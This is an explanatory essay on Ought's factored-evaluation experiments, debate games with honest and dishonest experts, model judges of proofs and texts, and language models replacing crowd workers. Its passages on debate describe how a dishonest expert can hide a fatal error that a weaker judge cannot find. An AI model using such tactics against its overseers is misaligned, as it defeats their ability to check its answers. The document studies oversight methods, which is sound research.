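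Ought gave four reasons for the change. First, if experts or trained models can already answer a question well, nobody needs to reproduce their answers through a tree of small steps. Second, checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Third, dividing any interesting task had required extremely large trees, and Ought's ideas for shrinking them, such as having experts summarise whole branches and opponents choose which branches to open, were already close to factored evaluation. Fourth, examples of people dividing tasks give a model something to imitate in training, but unlike verdicts on which of two answers is better, they don't measure how good an imperfect imitation is.

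### A judge between two experts

Ought turned factored evaluation into a game about album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters, or about 100 words. Two experts had read the whole review and gave different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to win with a wrong but plausible answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions before choosing. Both experts could quote the review, but the rules forbade lying about a quotation or its position in the text.

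Each question started a new round of the game. The experts gave competing answers, and a different judge with the same reading limit had to decide which answer was honest. That judge could ask further questions, and a branch ended only when a judge chose an answer without asking any. The judge represented a person supervising an AI system that knows more and has more time to think.

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a combined 150-plus hours a week on Ought's experiments, but the game had not reliably led judges to the honest answer. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the tactics players invented were specific to the game's rules or to music reviews. One of the more general ideas was for the judge to ask the experts what procedure to use to choose between them, and then follow it. Another was to have each expert set out a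 complete argument in a standard format at the start. Ought's own staff also found it hard to devise good strategies, and concluded that a few people needed to work on them intensively.

Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage, and a single mistake could let the malicious expert win. So Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and combine their answers.

The trees also became too large. If every judge asks six questions, two rounds produce 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions. One real tree reached that number and still had no answer to its top-level question after more than two months and 195 assignments done by 22 people. In a revised game called Most Interesting Branch, the two experts agreed to pursue a single path through the tree and conceded to each other everywhere else.

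### Claim trees about film reviews

For its next experiment, published in January 2020, Ought had experts write the whole argument in advance. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same expert then made the best case for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert chose quotations from the review to rebut it.

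Each argument, called a claim tree, came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, several subclaims supported the claim, and quotations supported each subclaim. Some depth-2 judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true. Others estimated how likely one subclaim was, given its quotations. Judges did not see the review or the other steps.

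The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Participants gave 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 on the 207 steps at depth 2.

### Percentiles and the weakest step

At least four people judged each step, and Ought passed the step if a chosen percentile of their estimates was above a set threshold. If four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the median is 25% and the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so with a threshold of 23% the step would pass on the median and fail on the 25th percentile. A low percentile therefore gives more influence to sceptical judges.

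A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed. Ought chose this weakest-step rule because it cared most about not accepting false claims, but the rule also makes true claims easy to reject. If judges pass sound steps 90% of the time, independently, a tree with four sound steps passes

0.9⁴ = 66%

of the time. Now suppose one of the four steps is faulty and judges pass it 40% of the time. The tree then passes 29% of the time (0.9³ × 0.4).

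Larger trees need much more reliable judges. A depth-2 tree had 4.2 steps on average, one for the main claim and about three for its subclaims. A depth-5 tree that branched at the same rate would have about 150 steps. Even if judges passed 99% of sound steps, only about 22% of sound trees of that size would pass. Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would eventually settle more claims than depth-2 trees. Achieving that would require either far better judges or a less strict rule.

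### Results at each depth

Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50% for both, and when they had to choose, they were right on 20 of 51 trees. Judges did better when they saw evidence, as the table shows. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that judges accepted. The first two columns include two trees that Ought left out of its main analysis.

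| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |

These figures are inflated because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall with precision above 80%. For example, in the depth-0 column, judges who had seen no evidence achieved perfect precision because the chosen settings accepted only two claims, and both were true. A judge who called every claim false would have been right 51% of the time.

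Other settings gave worse results at depth 2. Accuracy was 67% with the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, 59% with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%. Precision was only 60% in the last two cases. It would be fairer to choose the settings on one set of claims and test them on another.

The results also don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1. The combined judgments were right on 34 of 49 trees at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, and some depth-2 judges could read more text.

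With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest single estimate, so one sceptic could get a claim rejected, where a majority vote would have ignored them. Using the 1st percentile worked better here because most judges were too willing to accept claims. Average estimates were mostly above 50%, even for false claims. But each added judge also makes it more likely that the judges will reject a true claim by mistake. If a judge wrongly gives a sound step a very low estimate 5% of the time, a tree of four sound steps with seven judges each passes only 24% of the time (0.95²⁸).

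### Why judges accepted false claims and rejected true ones

Ought studied the errors using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted 12 true claims that failed and nine false claims that passed, although the precision it reported for these settings matches eight. Many trees had more than one problem.

| Error | Contributing cause | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted | Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 |
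| | A step was too complex | 8 |
| | Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| | The claim was not clearly false | 3 |
| | The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 |
| True claim rejected | Evidence was indirect | 6 |
| | The claim was not clearly true | 5 |
| | The tree gave too little clear evidence | 3 |
| | The claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 |
| | Subclaims were too specific | 3 |

One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both seemed to support the claim, and judges overlooked that neither showed the reviewer was glad about the political statement spreading. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

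Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations from a review called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from other parts of the review; one mentioned, for example, that one of the activists was a college graduate. But these clues were scattered through the review, and the rebutting expert could not fit them into a short quotation.

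Some true claims were also hard to support because the evidence was scattered. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Each sentence on its own is weak evidence, so a few short quotations do not convince a judge who has not read the rest.

### Which failures came from the people

The experts' mistakes contributed to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims. A second expert could have caught an ambiguous claim or an overly specific subclaim before any judge saw it, so the experts who built the trees were mostly responsible for these rejections.

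The cause of the judges' failure to notice missing evidence is less clear. Seven of the eight trees with this problem also had steps that were too complex, so even a careful person might have missed the gap. The rules made the problem worse because rebuttals had to be quotations, and nobody can quote a sentence that the review does not contain. If the rebutting expert could have written "none of these subclaims says that the reviewer welcomed the political message", the judges might have seen the problem at once. Ought suggested allowing such rebuttals but had not tested them.

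The format caused the failure in the high-school case, since someone who sees only "kids" and "brats" has good reason to think of teenagers. In the general pattern Ought described, someone who sees only the quotation would think a claim more than 60% likely, while someone who has read the whole review would think it less than 10% likely. A more careful judge would still give the wrong answer, because the task was to estimate how likely the claim was given the quotations.

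This may also partly explain why the judges accepted claims so readily. Their median estimate was 50% at depth 0, before they saw any evidence, and they leaned towards "true" only after reading evidence that an expert had chosen to persuade them.

The judges may have disagreed widely because some of them read carelessly, or because "how likely" is a vague question when the evidence is two short quotations. Ought suspected that the task was not clear enough. A group of ordinary judges who read the whole review would have helped to separate these causes. If they had agreed with one another, the short extracts would have been the likely problem.

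Later experiments found a limit that better judges may not overcome. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They give the example of a debater who argues that a huge number, known not to be prime, has no prime factors. The debater picks a suitable number *X* and says that there are no prime factors below *X* and none above it. At least one of these steps is false, but the honest debater cannot say which without factoring the number.

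The same can happen in a long argument about physics. If one of 100 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, a judge who checks ten steps at random finds the error only 10% of the time. Most Interesting Branch would not help, because the honest expert would not know which branch to choose.

### What Ought did next

Evans's post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) announced the film-review results. In a comment, the AI alignment writer Wei Dai asked whether this was the final update. Wei Dai thought the experiments did "not seem very conclusive" and could not find the further experiments Ought had talked about.

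Ought later said it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts. When a reader asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition, Ought's chief operating officer, writing as jungofthewon, replied "Outside of Elicit, not sure." Ought came to think that building products was one of the best ways to work on AI safety, and it also released software and a primer for dividing up reasoning. Its change of direction does not show that factored evaluation fails. The planned tests of deeper trees, written rebuttals and settings chosen in advance would have been better evidence of whether the method works.

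### Model judges with and without the source

In a related experiment, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*) had three model judges check the same texts with and without the source that each text was supposed to respect. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of faultless items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%. On one set of texts, the judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Using a better judge did not make up for a missing source, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

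In one case, a system wrongly answered that its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this answer found no error in any of three attempts. When the judge was also given the sources, it found the price range in them and flagged the error. Like the human judges at depth 0, the judge could not check a claim about a text without seeing the text.

A judge who saw only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as with all of it. This is encouraging for Ought's format, but Kumar and colleagues selected the text nearest to the claims being checked, whereas in Ought's experiment one expert chose quotations to support the claim. The evidence against the high-school claim was also spread across the review, and some of it, such as a passage about someone's college degree, might not look relevant to a claim about activists.

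### Single steps of a mathematical proof

The closest model counterpart to Ought's experiment uses mathematics. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini look for errors in 200 solutions to competition problems. In one version, each call included only the problem and a single step. In another, the model still judged a single step but could read the whole solution. It missed more errors and raised more false alarms when it was shown only one step.

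Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error. A judge that cannot see the earlier step cannot tell that it contains an error. But judging steps separately did not help much even when the judge could see the full solution. It took about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as one call that judged all the steps together.

In the method that worked best, a model first rewrote the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. Separate calls then checked whether each conclusion followed. One proof included an earlier result that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which does not follow. With the earlier result written out as a premise, the judge noticed the error. Ought's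 judges missed the same kind of gap in the claim about the film banned in China.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 proofs of research problems. Checking the proofs block by block found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54% for judging each proof as a whole, with about the same share of false alarms. But the block judges still depended on other nodes that saw more of the proof. The rewriting model sees the whole proof, and in the competition test, another call reviewed the judges' complaints against the original steps. Without this review, the method did worse than ordinary whole-proof judging.

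### Whether models also accept too much

Many model judges are too willing to call a step correct, even when they can see the whole argument. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on 1,860 steps that mathematicians had graded. The weaker models marked nearly every step as correct. The scores for GPT-4.1, now an old model, imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 14% of wrong ones. GPT-5 did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 87%.

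Models can also overlook missing evidence. One open model accepted a general claim from a proof that covered only one input, and it accepted an argument by cases that left out a case. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a cheaper model and GPT-5.4 disagreed about 17 proofs. The cheaper model was wrong about 13 of them. In 10 of those 13, it accepted a flawed proof, often one that used a promising approach but was incomplete.

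Model judges show a similar symptom to human judges, but the cause may differ. Ought's human judges did not favor "true" until they saw evidence. By contrast, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which early models judged statements honest 67% to 99% of the time. Reasoning models averaged 59%, so this default trust seems to have weakened.

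A single model's judgments can also vary. To study why, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, collected cases in which one model accepted a flawed step on some of its 16 attempts and rejected it on others. They could make a model stricter by changing its internal activity just before it wrote about a step. A stricter model caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions, much like Ought's judges under a higher threshold. Adjusting the strictness separately for each solution reduced this problem.

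Combining several attempts helps only under some combining rules. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments was barely better than a single judgment, while letting the model reason for longer helped considerably. Barkallah and colleagues accepted a proof only if every run accepted it. This is close to Ought's 1st-percentile rule and, like that rule, produces more false alarms.

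Models have also taken part in two-sided games like Ought's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether a critic's arguments help a weak model judge a stronger model's answer. It also cites Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best of the four, but all of them worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

A strict weakest-step rule can work well with a capable model that keeps track of the context. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had a model write out the full reasoning behind each step of 21 research-level proofs and accept a proof only if it could verify every step. This method rejected all 10 invalid proofs, whereas a model that judged each proof as a whole caught eight. The step-level check also failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. One of these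 relied on an unstated condition that specialists assume by convention. The model correctly identified that the condition does not hold in general, and it could not complete the step without it.

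## Language models put in the workers' places

One way to test whether models share a human failure is to keep the workflow and replace the workers with a model. A model does not hurry to earn more, so a fault that appears with both kinds of worker is more likely to come from the task decomposition. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (Allen, He and Gadiraju, 2023) describes such a swap for Find-Fix-Verify, with a different model in each round, but does not test it. Three other studies from 2023 and 2024 did put models into crowd workflows, though those models are now long out of date.

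### Six workflows rebuilt by students

Most early tests of models as crowd workers covered single steps, such as labelling a sentence. In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested longer series of steps by having students rebuild six published crowd workflows as a course assignment. The models could do some of the crowd's work, but their success varied with the skills each step required, how they were instructed, and how well the person setting up the workflow understood what models can do.

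Students built three different versions of Find-Fix-Verify. When they compared the shortened texts with those from a single prompt, their preferences were mixed. Student preferences are weak evidence of quality. But all three versions started from the same published workflow, so their differences show how much is left to the person who writes the prompts when a language model replaces the workers.

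Models usually needed more explicit instructions than crowd workers did, although vague instructions still caused workers trouble. Workers were also better at choosing which of several subtasks to do. Models seemed better at writing something different from a given example, whereas people tend to stay close to an example they have just seen. A web form can stop a person from entering a label that is not on the list, but a model gets the required format from the prompt and may not follow it.

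### Strategies that transfer and steps that do not

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, compares 68 papers on crowd workflows with 39 on chains, which are workflows made of model calls. It describes each workflow at three levels. An objective is what the designer wants, such as a shorter text that keeps its meaning. A strategy is a general way to achieve the objective, such as checking each edit before using it. A tactic is a specific way to carry out the strategy, including who does the work, what each step involves and how the steps connect. In Soylent, for example, the tactic for checking edits was a vote by new workers.

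Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that strategies transfer from people to models but tactics often have to change. For example, a requester can get varied suggestions by asking several people. Calling one model several times produces much more similar suggestions, so the designer has to vary the prompts or filter out repeats.

They reached this conclusion by rebuilding three workflows with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Besides Soylent, they rebuilt Cascade, which sorts a list of items into categories, and Mechanical Novel, which has workers suggest and make changes to a short story.

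| Workflow | Step for people | Change for GPT-3.5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Suggest categories for eight items | One item per call | The model tried to categorise several items together |
| Soylent | Edit, merge or delete text | A separate prompt for each | The model did better with one kind of edit at a time |
| Soylent | Shorten a phrase | A program checks that the phrase exists, the new one is shorter and no quotation has changed | The model invented phrases and altered quotations |
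| Mechanical Novel | Vote for the best suggestion | Three checks before the vote | Suggestions repeated earlier ones, were already in the story or were written as new story text |

Crowd workers had managed each of these steps without further division, so GPT-3.5 needed smaller steps than people did. It also had trouble with two demands in one prompt. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues listed earlier suggestions for a story and told the model to avoid them, it seemed to copy them more. A separate call that only compared a new suggestion with the old ones worked better.

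In the rebuilt Cascade, dividing the work prevented lost and invented items. When a single prompt asked for the whole set of categories, the model left out at least one item in 84% of attempts and invented 51 items over 129 attempts. Cascade's workflow lost none and could not invent any, because a program kept the list and sent each item through every step. The two methods made similar numbers of mistakes in placing the items. The workflow averaged about 18,900 model calls and 44 minutes, compared with one call and 24 seconds for the single prompt.

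### The rebuilt Soylent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the shortening workflow on 100 news articles of more than 500 words. When asked only to shorten an article, GPT-3.5 returned about 126 words on average. When asked for a particular length, it came close to a target of 100 words but missed longer targets. The workflow was more precise at longer lengths because it offered many small edits that the user could combine. It could not make deep cuts, and neither could Soylent's crowd, whose shortest versions kept at least 78% of the text. This shared limit probably comes from the method, since a worker who edits separate phrases cannot reorganise the whole text.

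They also ran the workflow on the five texts from Soylent's evaluation and compared the results without knowing whether the crowd or the model had made each edit. The crowd had edited 42 phrases and 12 whole sentences, while the model edited 12 phrases and 36 whole sentences. The crowd's versions contained grammatical errors, unlike the model's. Both had abrupt transitions because each worker edits one part without seeing how others are changing the text around it.

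Replacing the workers with a model therefore removed one fault, left another and introduced a third, the invented phrases. The checks also had to change. Checking for grammar became less important, while GPT-3.5 had difficulty judging whether an edit had changed the meaning. Keeping Soylent's original checks would have meant testing for a fault that was now rare and missing the invented phrases.

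In another test, the model had to find, fix and verify in one answer to a single prompt. The results were closer to the workflow's than an ordinary prompt's were, but less accurate on length. This took one call and 43 seconds, while the full workflow took 127 calls and 105 seconds, and the original crowd had taken between 44 minutes and about eight hours.

### Stories with repeated scenes

Mechanical Novel had a similar problem with transitions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 200 crowd workers choose between stories from the rebuilt workflow and stories from a single prompt. The workflow won on originality by 137 votes to 63 and on imagery by 124 to 76, but lost narrowly on plot and coherence. It led 112 to 88 overall, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Length may also have affected the votes, since the workflow's stories averaged 643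 words and the single-prompt stories averaged 276.

Three of the workflow's stories revealed the same information more than once, and in another, "she" could mean either of two characters. GPT-3.5 had revised one scene at a time, with only a summary of the rest, to stay within its context window. A person given the same summary could easily have made the same mistakes.

### A well-run crowd compared with GPT-4

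On the scientific abstracts that He and colleagues used, the best crowd result matched a biomedical expert's answers 81.5% of the time, slightly below GPT-4's 83.6%. Combining the two raised agreement to 87.5%. A computer scientist who knew the labelling scheme well agreed with the expert 85.9% of the time, so the combination did slightly better than a second trained person.

The crowd's accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers processed the labels. With the page design that later gave the best results, a simple majority vote was right only 44.2% of the time. To reach 81.5%, the researchers had to remove every label from the workers they had barred, which left 129 of 199 workers, and use a version of Dawid-Skene that estimates one accuracy for each worker. The crowd labels cost $4,508 and took weeks of preparation and checking, while GPT-4 cost $122 and took two days to set up and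 run.

Combining GPT-4 with the crowd could help only because they made different mistakes. The share of each kind of text that they recognised shows where their mistakes differed.

| Kind of text | Best crowd result | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 77% | 91% |
| Purpose | 62% | 84% |
| Method | 85% | 87% |
| Finding | 85% | 78% |
| Other | 29% | 90% |

The crowd's labels corrected GPT-4 mainly on findings. If the two had erred independently, both would have been wrong on about 3% of items (0.164 × 0.185), and a perfect method of choosing between them would have been right on 97%. Combining them in practice removed about a quarter of GPT-4's errors.

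Only two of the 16 ways of combining the labels did better than GPT-4 alone. In a majority vote, the crowd's many labels outvoted GPT-4's single one, and accuracy was no higher than 61%. When He and colleagues kept all 199 workers, the one-accuracy version of Dawid-Skene scored 51.7% without GPT-4 and 87.3% with it. GPT-4's labels probably helped the algorithm identify which workers to trust, because GPT-4 had labelled every item and most workers had labelled only some. If so, part of the gain came from weighting the crowd's labels better, not only from GPT-4 and the crowd having different strengths.

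One researcher read 200 of the crowd's disagreements with the expert and 200 of GPT-4's to find out why the labels differed. Ambiguous text accounted for 32.5% of the crowd's disagreements and 41% of GPT-4's. The right label depended on the surrounding text in 13.5% of the crowd's disagreements and 26.5% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 had received the whole abstract each time, so it had the context but did not always use it correctly. The researcher found no clear cause for 41% of the crowd's disagreements and 15% of GPT-4's. Carelessness may explain some of these, since it leaves no pattern in the text.

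### Newer models and clearer instructions

Later models compare better with trained people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, followed the same written rules as 165 crowd workers and the three researchers. Apart from one older, weaker model, the recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less often.

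People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified an unclear set of rules, agreement rose among people and between people and capable models. This result is stronger evidence of a shared cause than similar error rates, because changing the suspected cause affected both kinds of worker. It also fits the earlier experiments on ambiguous instructions.

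The comparison may favour the models, because the researchers wrote most of the rules with GPT-5.5's help and followed advice on writing prompts. But they found the same patterns with the original, more detailed rules from three of the studies. High agreement also does not prove the labels are right. Each label was a single step, so the study did not test how well models build on one another's work.

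A model can also be too consistent to replace people. Ferrazzo (2025), in *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?*, repeated an experiment in which 34 Spanish-English bilinguals chose a Spanish article, masculine "el" or feminine "la", for English nouns in Spanish sentences. GPT-4o-mini answered in 34 separate runs. When the noun's Spanish translation was feminine, people chose "la" 62% of the time and the model 80%. The original study was about how bilinguals speak, so a speaker who chose "el" for these nouns did not make a mistake, and the model's greater regularity is an error for that purpose. Ferrazzo nevertheless describes the model as outperforming people.

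### Whether one model can do the whole job

Some of the task divisions used in 2023 are no longer necessary. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cut long articles into groups of ten sentences and reduced stories from six scenes to four because GPT-3.5 could not process more text. Current models can read texts of this length whole.

Using separate workers may also matter less with models than with people. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one model carried out all the steps of a workflow in a single conversation. It did about as well as separate agents running on the same model, and cost less because the software could reuse the processing it had already done on earlier text. In Soylent, separating the human workers kept fixers from voting for their own edits. Separation achieves less when the fixer and the verifier are copies of one model with the same weaknesses.

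Some models still benefit from dividing a job into planning and doing. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested this on business software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a separate planner raised the success rate by 6.8 percentage points on one platform, where tasks often involved several linked records. On another platform, a single agent did slightly better. A stronger configuration succeeded about 79% of the time with or without the planner, but the single agent was cheaper. The study suggests that the division mainly makes up for limits in a model's reasoning about complicated tasks.

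*Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) reports that a workflow designed by a model was about 12% less accurate than a single agent on the original benchmark tasks, and cost more. When the researchers combined tasks into more complex ones, the single agent's results fell sharply, and the workflow did better with a similar amount of computation. This test was preliminary, and the researchers built the harder tasks to require coordination.

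This fits Anchan and Sen's ledger example, in which dividing tasks harmed short ones and helped longer ones. They also cite Tran and Kiela, who found that when single agents and teams processed the same amount of text, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts. Dividing a task also doesn't help when workers get the pieces wrong, as GPT-4o did on the share-trading problems.

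Dividing a task therefore helps most when workers can do the pieces but not the whole. As models improve, they will likely be able to do tasks such as shortening a page of text without dividing them, and dividing will be most useful for larger tasks. The 2026 studies support this only indirectly, because they used workflows designed for models and did not repeat the Soylent or Mechanical Novel comparisons with newer models.

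### What a swap can and cannot show

Researchers designed crowd workflows to deal with human faults, such as the lazy worker's habit of fixing only the easiest error. A model without that habit may gain nothing from Find-Fix-Verify's separate rounds but still lose information between them. A poor result may mean only that the workflow doesn't suit the model. Designers can adapt the steps, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did by trial and error, but this changes the workflow as well as the worker.

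A better test would have people and models each do the task both whole and divided. Suppose people score 50% on the whole task and 70% when it is divided, while a model scores 80% both ways. Dividing the task would then have corrected a weakness in people that either doesn't affect the model or affects it too little for the gain to outweigh what is lost when work passes between steps. Removing one step at a time could help distinguish these two explanations. Without results for people on Soylent's undivided task, the comparison with GPT-3.5 cannot show how much the division helped each kind of worker.

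A model may also have seen the test during training. He et al. avoided this by using recent papers, but every earlier comparison they reviewed used texts that were at least partly online before the model's training data ended. A model trained on both the texts and their correct labels can score well without being able to label new texts.

Newer human results have a different weakness. Veselovsky and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that if crowd workers use language models, their answers are no longer a human standard for judging models. Suppose people working alone are right 60% of the time and a model 84%. If 30% of the crowd's answers come from that model, the crowd appears to be right 67% of the time, and the gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to 17. In their study, He and colleagues could not rule this out, though each label took only seconds, so workers had little reason to copy text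 into a chatbot.

Avoiding one of these problems can make the other worse. Soylent's workers had no language models to consult, but its texts and some of its edits have been online since 2010, so they may be in a model's training data. New texts are less likely to be, but workers hired today to edit them may use a model. Researchers can avoid both problems by using new texts and supervising the workers, which costs much more than posting the job online.
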